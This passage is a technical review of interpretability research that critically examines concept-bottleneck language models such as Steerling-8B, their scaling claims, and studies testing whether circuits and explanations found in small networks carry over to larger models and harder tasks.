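The known part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for the labelled concepts. The unknown part, û, is a similar sum for 101,196 further concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The final layer is linear, so the logit of any token y is also the sum of three contributions:

logit of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Here W_y is the final layer's list of weights for token y. The contributions add up exactly to the logit, so a logit of 4 for the word "vote" might consist of 2 from known concepts such as elections, 1.5 from unknown ones and 0.5 from the residual.

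The module also covers only the last step. A user can see that the elections concept made "vote" more likely, but not how the earlier layers detected that the text was about elections. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make every neuron or attention head understandable. By the definition of interpretability used here, the module makes a useful but small part of the network interpretable.

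To encourage the model to use the concepts, the researchers randomly remove the residual during training and sometimes replace the predicted concepts with the true labels. They also add three loss terms that reward the model for detecting the labelled concepts, leaving little in the residual, and keeping the known and unknown parts separate.

They score the result in four ways:

- **Concept loss** measures how well the module detects labelled concepts in a passage. If it gives a concept the probabilities k₁, k₂, …, kₙ at the tokens it scores, the chance that the concept appears at least once is p = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ). The loss is −ln p if the label is present and −ln(1 − p) if it is absent, averaged over all concepts.
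- **Concept independence loss** measures the overlap between the known and unknown parts. It is ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(n − 1)), where Φ and Ψ list the known and unknown vectors for n tokens after subtracting their averages, and d is the length of each vector. It is zero if the two parts are uncorrelated.
- **Concept contribution** is the share of a logit that comes from concepts, (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|). In the example with "vote", it is (2 + 1.5)/4, or 87.5%.
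- **Known concept alignment** measures whether a concept's vector promotes suitable words. A language model sees the concept's name, its description and the tokens it promotes most, and rates the match from 1 to 5.

### A small offset in the exponents

Madsen and colleagues compared four families of models: ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the module. A diffusion language model fills in hidden tokens within a block of text in any order, instead of always predicting the next one.

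For each family, they chose four compute budgets and trained models of several sizes at each, adjusting the amount of text to fit the budget. They estimated the lowest loss at each budget, then fitted a curve proportional to C^α. They also fitted a separate formula to estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data:

| Family | Exponent α | Estimated loss floor |
|---|---|---|
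| Next-token | −0.060 | 1.86 |
| Next-token with module | −0.070 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with module | −0.072 | 1.94 |

The paper concludes that the module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed offset and that its cost doesn't grow with scale. Some evidence supports the claim about growth. The module grows much more slowly than the rest of the model, so it makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 4% in one with 8 billion parameters. The loss also falls at least as quickly with the module as without it.

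The scaling exponent describes how quickly the loss falls with compute, not how high it is. If an interpretable model's loss were always 10% above an ordinary model's, the two would have the same exponent, but on the next-token curve the interpretable model would need about five times the compute to reach the same loss. The gap in loss at each compute budget is a better measure of how much worse the interpretable model performs.

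Madsen and colleagues suggest that the concept library is too big for the smallest models, which raises their loss and makes the later improvement look steeper. This is probably right, and it means the exponents partly measure how badly the smallest models did. Taken literally, the exponents would also imply that interpretable models eventually overtake ordinary ones, and the loss floors would imply that they end up far ahead.

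The comparison also covers a narrow range of compute. Madsen and colleagues describe their study as covering three orders of magnitude, but the budgets in this comparison run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Their large model, Steerling-8B, used 246 times the largest of these budgets and had no ordinary counterpart to compare it with. Its loss was 2.72, against a forecast of 2.61. The budgets also exclude the compute spent on labelling the training text.

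In one of their smaller experiments, Madsen and colleagues trained a model of about a billion parameters with and without the residual. Removing the residual forced every prediction through the concepts, but accuracy on HellaSwag fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance. They decided to keep the residual.

### Whether the interpretability scores really improve with scale

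All four scores improved with compute in both families that had the module. In Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), the company's summary from August, this is evidence against the expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. The researchers fitted each score m in two ways:

m(C) = e ± A·C^(−β)

m(P, D) = e ± (A_P·P^(−α) + A_D·D^(−β))

C is compute, P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and e is the value the score approaches. The other letters are constants fitted separately in each formula, and the sign depends on whether a lower or higher score is better. In the second formula, concept loss and independence loss improve mainly with more parameters, while alignment improves mainly with more training tokens, so no single way of dividing a compute budget between parameters and tokens is best for all four scores.

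This could be useful to someone planning to train such a model, but it is weak evidence about interpretability in general. Concept loss and independence loss are terms in the training loss, and training also rewards a high concept contribution, so it is not very surprising that larger models do better on all three. Alignment is a more independent test because the smaller models were not directly trained for it. Steerling-8B had a later training phase that rewarded concepts for promoting suitable words, but its alignment score barely changed, from 3.73 to 3.77.

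An ordinary model has no concept module, so it can't receive any of these scores. The results therefore don't show that a model with the module is more interpretable than one without it. Comparing their interpretability, or placing them on the same frontier, would require a score that applies to both, such as how well people predict each model's outputs after studying its internals.

A low concept loss also means little without a baseline that ignores the text. Steerling-8B has a concept loss of 0.002, but nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage, so a module that ignored the text could have a similar loss. If each passage had ten labels, giving every concept a probability of 10/33,732 would produce a loss of 0.0027. With five labels per passage and a probability of 5/33,732, the loss would be 0.0015.

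Concept contribution counts unknown concepts as well as known ones. In the example with "vote", the contribution would still be 87.5% if the known concepts contributed 0.1 and the unknown ones 3.4. Reporting the known share separately would show how much of a prediction comes from concepts that people defined. The independence loss depends on the size of the vectors, so doubling both parts multiplies the loss by 16 even though their correlation stays the same.

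The fits are loose as well. Compute alone explains between 49% and 75% of the variation in the scores, and parameters and tokens together explain between 62% and 94%. The forecasts for Steerling-8B, made from the smaller models, were as follows:

| Score | Steerling-8B | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
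| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.55 | 2.16 | 0.62 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Alignment (higher is better) | 3.77 | 3.87 | 3.97 |

Steerling-8B beat one forecast for independence loss and missed the other by a factor of 2.5. The missed forecast comes from the formula that fitted the smaller models better. Guide Labs mentions only the forecast the model beat. Extra training can also make independence loss worse. It rose sharply in the last third of the main training run and reached 2.86 after the final stage, which taught the model to follow instructions.

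### Steerling-8B and its peers

Madsen and colleagues also claim that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of similar models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is roughly accurate before instruction training, when Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven standard tests and six comparison models average 57.8%, a relative gap of about 11%. After instruction training, Steerling-8B averages 33.6% on a different set of six tests and five comparison models average 45.4%, a relative gap of 26%.

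The average depends heavily on one test. Steerling-8B has a higher average than two older models, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, largely because it scores 44.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while they score 13.1% and 17.4%. Without GSM8K, both older models have higher averages than Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B scored 14.0% on GSM8K before Guide Labs gave it another round of training with more maths and code.

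The models differ in their training text, design and compute, so this comparison can't isolate the concept module's effect on performance. The gap might come from using less compute, and good data might hide part of the module's effect. Training the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same text without the module would isolate that effect, though it would be expensive. Guide Labs also offers Steerling-8B to users through a product called Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the module barely reduces performance, which makes independent replication especially valuable.

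### An artefact of design

In June 2026, Barbiero and colleagues made a stronger claim, that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Their theory, the Standard Interpretable Model, first describes the person who has to understand a model as having a vocabulary of concepts and a limited capacity for reasoning. A model is interpretable to that person if it uses the concepts as the person does, bases its predictions only on those concepts, and combines them in a way the person can follow.

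Barbiero and colleagues accept that these requirements limit accuracy. If Z is the input, C is the set of concepts computed from it, Y is the right answer and Ŷ is the interpretable model's prediction, then

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

where I(Y; Z) measures how much Z reveals about Y. For example, suppose the concepts show that the next word is an animal, but eight animals are equally likely. A model that uses only these concepts can't get its average loss on that word below ln 8, or 2.08, even if the full text makes it obvious that the animal is a horse.

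They add a residual that supplies the missing information, under two conditions. *Isolation* means that the residual can't influence how the concept part learns, so switching the residual off leaves the same interpretable model as training without it. *Consistency* means that changing a concept has the same effect on the full model's logits as on the interpretable part's.

The experiments used small language models trained on simple stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. A model that used only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the concept-only model's loss was more than 2.3 higher. Adding a residual closed most of this gap, and the paper's own design did best among the interpretable models. The paper's abstract describes such models as matching ordinary ones, but the results section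 reports only that models with a residual came "within a small factor" of the ordinary model's perplexity. Even a factor of 1.5 would raise the loss by 0.41.

Barbiero and colleagues' design did preserve some control. With an unrestricted residual, changing a concept had only about a third of the effect it had in the concepts-only model, and their design roughly doubled that. But with the residual switched off, perplexity went back to about the level of the concepts-only model. Most of the improvement in fluency therefore came from the residual, which nobody had made interpretable.

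Calling the trade-off an "artefact of design" is therefore partly true but misleading. An accurate model can have an interpretable part, which is useful if the user mainly wants to inspect or change a few concepts. But someone who wants to know how the model produces its outputs still faces the trade-off when deciding how much to leave to the residual.

Barbiero and colleagues found that, among Steerling-8B's labelled concepts, predictions depended almost entirely on about 500, which is still a lot for a person to read. Limiting the model to 16 made the list readable but made its predictions worse. The study isn't fully independent of Guide Labs, because Barbiero gave feedback on the company's paper.

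### When a constraint costs little

Some researchers argue that a constraint on a network avoids a large loss of accuracy only if it matches the structure of the problem. Requiring a bracket classifier to use a single running depth should not reduce accuracy when there is one type of bracket, because the depth is all it needs. With two types, the same constraint is just as easy to understand, but it would prevent the classifier from rejecting `({)}`.

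How much accuracy a network loses when it is made interpretable probably depends on the task and the constraint, which would explain much of the disagreement about the size of the loss. A short list of rules can work well on a table because people have already chosen columns that matter. A language model restricted to a few hundred topic labels performs badly because the labels leave out most of what determines the next word in a story. Weight sparsity assumes less about which concepts matter, but the network still has to compute with few connections, which current hardware does inefficiently.

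A weak interpretability constraint can preserve accuracy by barely changing the model. If the model has a large enough residual, which bypasses the interpretable concepts, it can predict almost as it would without the constraint. Strengthening the constraint makes predictions depend more on the concepts, but accuracy falls if the concepts don't fit the problem. Researchers who report a small loss of accuracy should therefore also report how much of the prediction bypasses the concepts.

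A constraint that matched the problem very well could even improve accuracy or reduce the compute needed. Convolutional networks, for example, are constrained to look for the same patterns everywhere in an image, which improves performance because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. Developers would adopt such a constraint for its performance alone. This would help interpretability, but it could also make models more capable before anyone understood them well enough to make them safe.

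Nobody knows whether language has a structure that people could discover and build into a model this way. One hope is that studying an interpretable version of an older model would reveal it. A researcher who worked on the weight-sparse models doubts this, because ordinary capabilities research would probably save far more compute for the same effort. He still thinks an interpretable model that lags the best ones by a factor of 100 in compute would be well worth having for learning how such models work.

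## Testing whether a finding carries over to harder tasks and larger models

Researchers study small networks on easy tasks partly in the hope of learning something about large networks on hard ones. Three things might carry over:

- **The circuit.** A larger network, or the same network on a harder task, may use the mechanism found in the easy case.
- **The method.** A technique that finds faithful circuits in small networks may also find them in large ones, even if the circuits are different.
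- **The ranking.** A model that scores as more interpretable than another on easy tasks may still do so on hard ones, even if both scores get much worse.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a sparse model's circuit might grow from 10 edges on an easy task to 1,000 on a hard one, while a dense model's grows from 160 to 16,000. Neither model could be using its old circuit unchanged, but the sparse model's circuit would still be 16 times smaller than the dense model's.

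### A test with brackets at depths 1 to 4

The following procedure tests whether an explanation carries over to harder inputs:

1. Build several levels of a task that differ in difficulty and as little else as possible.
2. Explain how the network performs the easiest level.
3. Write down what the explanation implies for the next level, including which inputs the network should get wrong.
4. Run the network on that level and compare.
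5. If the prediction fails, report the level, revise the explanation and continue from there.

Bracket matching suits this procedure because its difficulty is easy to adjust. Suppose a network reads the start of a string with round, square and curly brackets, and has to choose the next closing bracket. The depth of an opening bracket is the number of brackets open once it has been added. Each of the first three rules below works perfectly up to some depth and fails at the next:

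| Rule: match the latest opening bracket… | Works up to depth | String that exposes it | Rule's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| …of any kind | 1 | `([]` | `]` | `)` |
| …whose depth is odd or even, like the current depth | 2 | `([{}]` | `}` | `)` |
| …at the current depth, treating depths 3 and above as the same | 3 | `([{()` | `)` | `}` |
| …at the current depth | Any | None | | |

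In `([{}]`, only the round bracket is still open, so the current depth is 1. The odd-even rule selects the latest opening bracket at an odd depth, which is the curly one at depth 3, so it gives the wrong answer.

A researcher can't tell which of the last three rules the network uses from its answers on strings of depth 1 and 2. But if its activations record only whether the depth is odd or even, the researcher can predict that it will fail on `([{}]` and succeed on `([{`, which also reaches depth 3. That is much more informative than predicting that accuracy will fall.

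The prediction should be compared with a baseline. If the network is right on 95% of the depth-3 strings, someone who knows nothing about it could predict that it will always be right and be correct 95% of the time. A good explanation should identify the 5% that the network gets wrong. The test should also control for string length, since a complete string of depth 4 has at least eight brackets and the network might fail because of the length rather than the depth.

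The result means different things depending on the training data. If one network trained on all four depths, the test measures how much of its behaviour the explanation covers. If it trained only on depths 1 and 2, the network may fail at depth 3, and a good explanation should predict how it fails. Training a new network at each level tests whether different networks learn the same mechanism.

### Explanations that fit only familiar inputs

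Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, ran a similar test on two-layer transformers. They trained the networks on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The networks were nearly perfect on new arrangements of brackets, but only about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than in training. They seemed to use something like the last rule in the table, with the first layer computing the depth and the second attending to the latest unmatched bracket.

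Researchers often simplify a network before explaining it. Friedman and colleagues compressed the queries and keys of the second layer's attention head, then compared the simplified network's behavior with the original's. With four dimensions left, the simplified network gave almost the same answers as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements its answers often differed, although the original got nearly all of them right. The compressed version kept coarse information, such as whether a depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the network needed for new arrangements.

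Someone who trusted this simplified network would have predicted too many failures. When Friedman and colleagues instead made the head attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, the network became slightly more accurate than the original on very deep strings, so someone who trusted that version would have predicted too few.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests that compression can mislead because a network may represent an easy feature more strongly than a hard one that it also uses. In one small network, keeping only the two strongest directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until at least four directions were kept.

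The results on computer code were less clear. Friedman and colleagues trained slightly larger models on Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but just as well on more deeply nested Java. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords, which a model can often predict from the last few characters.

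Ablations can mislead in the same way. When Li and colleagues made all attention uniform in their bracket classifiers, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on unfamiliar strings changed substantially, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. A component that seems unnecessary on familiar inputs may therefore matter a great deal on unfamiliar ones. These are all small models, but the pronoun circuits that failed on same-gender prompts had a similar problem, since their flaws couldn't be detected with the data used to find them.

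### A bracket counter that predicted new mistakes

Gao and colleagues provide the best example of a circuit that predicted behaviour on harder inputs. Their weight-sparse model had to close a Python list with `]` if it was flat or `]]` if it was nested. The circuit works in three steps:

1. A detector becomes active on each opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages the detector's activation over all the tokens so far.
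3. A second head checks whether the average is above a threshold, and if so, promotes `]]`.

The average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. Here are invented numbers with a threshold of 0.15:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
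| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]` |

The circuit predicts the mistakes in the last two rows, and the full model made both. On long lists, the model's errors closely followed the strength of the channel that carries the average. These predictions are impressive because the model's performance on short lists doesn't show that a stray bracket in a comment would confuse it.

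The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar capability. This suggests that they also average over the text, but a model could fail on a long list for other reasons. A more specific test would be to add two unmatched brackets in a comment before the long nested list. This would raise the average to 4/22, or 0.18, so a model that averages should answer correctly again.

The finding covers new inputs and models of similar capability, but not larger models or deeper nesting. The circuit only distinguishes flat lists from nested ones. A list of depth 3 would raise the average further, but nothing in the circuit determines when to output `]]]`, so a model that can close such lists correctly needs at least one more component.

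*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests a more general way of predicting mistakes. In one of its five tasks, a language model has to judge whether an item's price lies between two amounts. Researchers first use questions in dollars to locate the activations that record how the price compares with each limit. For a new question in lira, they copy those activations into the model's runs on several of the dollar questions. If the model then gives the dollar questions the same answer it gave the lira question, it is probably still using the known mechanism, and its answer to the lira question is more likely to be right.

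This method separated right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar inputs better than either the model's own confidence or classifiers trained on activations chosen without regard to the mechanism. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of about 14% over earlier methods in AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The method requires a mechanism that is already known, and they took theirs from earlier research. Lee and colleagues still describe detecting failures to generalise as a significant challenge for interpretability.

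### Bridges between sparse and dense models

A more direct way to connect a sparse model to a dense one is to train the sparse model to match it. Gao and colleagues did this with *bridges*, small networks placed before every attention and MLP layer that translate one model's activations into the other's. They trained the sparse model and the bridges to translate activations accurately and to preserve the dense model's predictions when part of the computation ran in one model and part in the other.

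Researchers can then find a meaningful channel in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. Gao and colleagues tried this on two tasks with four-layer models. In the first, they gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark and set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it takes for a single quotation mark. After translation, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they changed a channel that records whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to add a colon after `return True`, where it doesn't belong, but the effect was weaker.

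This shows that the bridges can find directions that control the dense model's behaviour. It doesn't show that sparse and dense models learn the same circuits when trained separately, because these two were trained to correspond. The dense model might also compute the type of quotation mark differently from the sparse model and merely store the result in a form the bridge can translate. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary, and they chose both channels by hand.

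If bridges work in larger models, nobody will need to build a sparse model as capable as the best dense ones. Gao and colleagues would also use bridges to explain an existing model on a narrow set of inputs.

### The same algorithm in larger models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks, including indirect object identification and subject-verb agreement. For each task at each of 154 stages of training, they found a small set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

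The components often changed while the algorithm stayed the same. In the model with 160 million parameters, one attention head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, but other heads took over. Tigges and colleagues worked out that model's algorithm for indirect object identification and measured how much each step contributed in the larger models. The main steps remained important in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, though the larger models also used a kind of head that the smaller one didn't.

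The circuits tended to have more nodes in larger models, with a correlation between model size and node count of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. So an explanation of the algorithm may carry over to a larger model even though a measurement of circuit size does not. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a wider range of algorithms. They also studied only one family of models, trained on the same data in much the same way.

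Later work supports the distinction between an algorithm and the components that carry it out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares circuits found under five input conditions. The accuracy retained by the connections common to all five was 71% in the smallest Pythia model but only 14% in one with 1.4 billion parameters. Including connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the resulting gap in accuracy. Connections specific to one condition also usually helped in another. The likely explanation is that larger models have several routes for the same computation, and the search finds a different one each time.

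*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) predicts a larger model's circuit from the importance of each component in a small model's circuit, after learning which components of the two models correspond. Across two model families and six tasks, the predicted circuits were often faithful, and sometimes more faithful than circuits found directly in the larger model with a standard method. But the predictions got worse for harder pairs of models.

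Even a small change to the task can change the mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for different versions of the same task. In 7 of 136 pairs of versions, neither version's circuit explained the other version. In some other pairs, only one of the circuits did, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other. The low number of two-way failures is reassuring, but some of them involved indirect object identification, probably the most thoroughly studied task of this kind. Researchers should therefore try several versions of a task at one level before they blame a failed prediction on the next level being harder.

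*What, Where, and How* (2026) compares two models of computer code and finds that both have circuits for the same concepts, but they process those concepts at different depths and build up the circuits differently. A comparison of only two models can't show whether the data, the design or the random starting weights caused these differences.

### Comparing mechanisms without explaining them

These studies compare known circuits or algorithms. Sun and Toneva's method, which distinguished GPT-2 from Pythia, needs only a way to change each network without changing its mechanism.

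The method first identifies components of network A that don't affect its behaviour on the task, and alters them to produce a variant, A\*. It does the same for network B. It then tests whether A's hidden activations are closer to those of A\* than to those of B, measuring closeness by how accurately a linear map can convert one set into the other. If A and B use the same mechanism, B is effectively another variant of A, so A should be closer to A\* only about half the time. If they use different mechanisms, A should almost always be closer to A\*.

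Each round makes this comparison once from A's side and once from B's. If s is the number of "yes" answers in n rounds, the score, called *congruity*, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. If 11 answers are "yes", s/n is 1.1 and congruity is 0.9, so the networks probably share a mechanism. If 19 are "yes", congruity is 0.1.

If a small model and a large one have high congruity on a task, a researcher can study the small one and have some reason to apply the explanation to the large one, which could save a lot of work. In the bracket test, researchers could compare the congruity of networks trained at depths 2 and 3 before trying to explain either. The same comparison would also be a good way to check whether Gao and colleagues' dense models share the sparse model's bracket counter.

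Sun and Toneva also tested whether GPT-2 predicts the next word using the same mechanism it uses to name a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens, and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend more on grammar. The overall figure is hard to interpret because networks that sorted numbers by different procedures had an average congruity of 0.43 in the calibration experiment. Interpreting a score therefore requires other scores from the same setting, including some for pairs known to share a mechanism and some for pairs known not to.

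The method also requires knowing which components don't matter, so a mistake in finding the circuit produces the wrong variants. Sun and Toneva's mathematical guarantee is weaker for vague interpretations, because a description such as "the network finds the right name" fits so many different networks that two networks sharing it is weak evidence that they are similar.

### When the method scales better than the explanation

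The largest model in these studies is Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how it produces the matching letter in a multiple-choice question once it has identified the correct answer. When required to answer with a letter, a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, barely above chance, while Chinchilla scored 68%. The researchers therefore couldn't make the task harder while keeping the model small, a common problem in testing whether explanations scale.

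The standard methods worked. Lieberum and colleagues found that 45 of the 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers had a large direct effect on the answer. When they copied the outputs of these 45 from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer. The most interesting of the 45 were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it.

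The explanation of these heads held up less well. Their queries and keys could be compressed to three dimensions without harming performance on ordinary questions. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these dimensions represented a position in a list, such as "third item". If so, the heads should work with any labels:

| Change to the question | Result with the compressed heads |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between answers | Little change |
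| No introductory sentence | Little change |
| Random letters instead of A, B, C and D | Recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers instead of letters | The heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The result for numbers is weak evidence against the explanation, because Chinchilla itself did badly on those questions. The result for random letters is stronger evidence against it. The heads seem to represent partly a position in a list and partly the specific letters A to D. A study that tested only ordinary questions would have missed this and reported a simple three-dimensional mechanism.

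Later work has not removed the difficulty seen in Chinchilla, which is now an old model. Researchers have applied better methods to modern models with several billion parameters, and the small neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B suggest that these methods still work. But finding a circuit that is faithful on one set of prompts is still much easier than explaining the circuit well enough to predict what happens on another set.

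### Whether the ranking of models survives

There is less evidence about whether rankings of models carry over than about whether circuits or methods do. Sparse models had smaller circuits than dense ones on both Python code and simple stories. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* also ranks sparse models higher, based on how many of their weights it could describe. So the ranking held when the data changed and when the metric changed, but only among small models.

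Rankings of methods may also fail to carry over to harder tasks and larger models. Korznikov and colleagues compared an SAE with a transcoder on their sparse model, whose neurons provide a known set of features. The transcoder recovered the neurons' output directions much more accurately, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 against 0.47. It also did better at two other sparsity levels and with two other designs, each with three random seeds. These repeats are a good check against luck, but all the comparisons used one layer of one small model.

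Ranking only two models is a poor test of whether a finding carries over, because their order would stay the same half the time by chance. With five models there are ten pairs, and a researcher can count how many keep their order from one level to the next. If the rankings at the two levels were unrelated, five pairs would keep their order on average. The test also needs tasks on which every model reaches the accuracy threshold, and weight-sparse models will usually be the first to fall below it as tasks get harder.

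For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues forecast the scores of one design rather than the ranking of several, and their forecasts were only partly accurate. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models are too small for a large-scale test. They were limited to tens of millions of nonzero weights because larger models were hard to keep interpretable, and Chinchilla has roughly a thousand times as many weights. Even if the method did scale, Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, perhaps too large for people to study without help from AI. They also raise a worse possibility, that capable models perform some tasks in ways that have no simple description.
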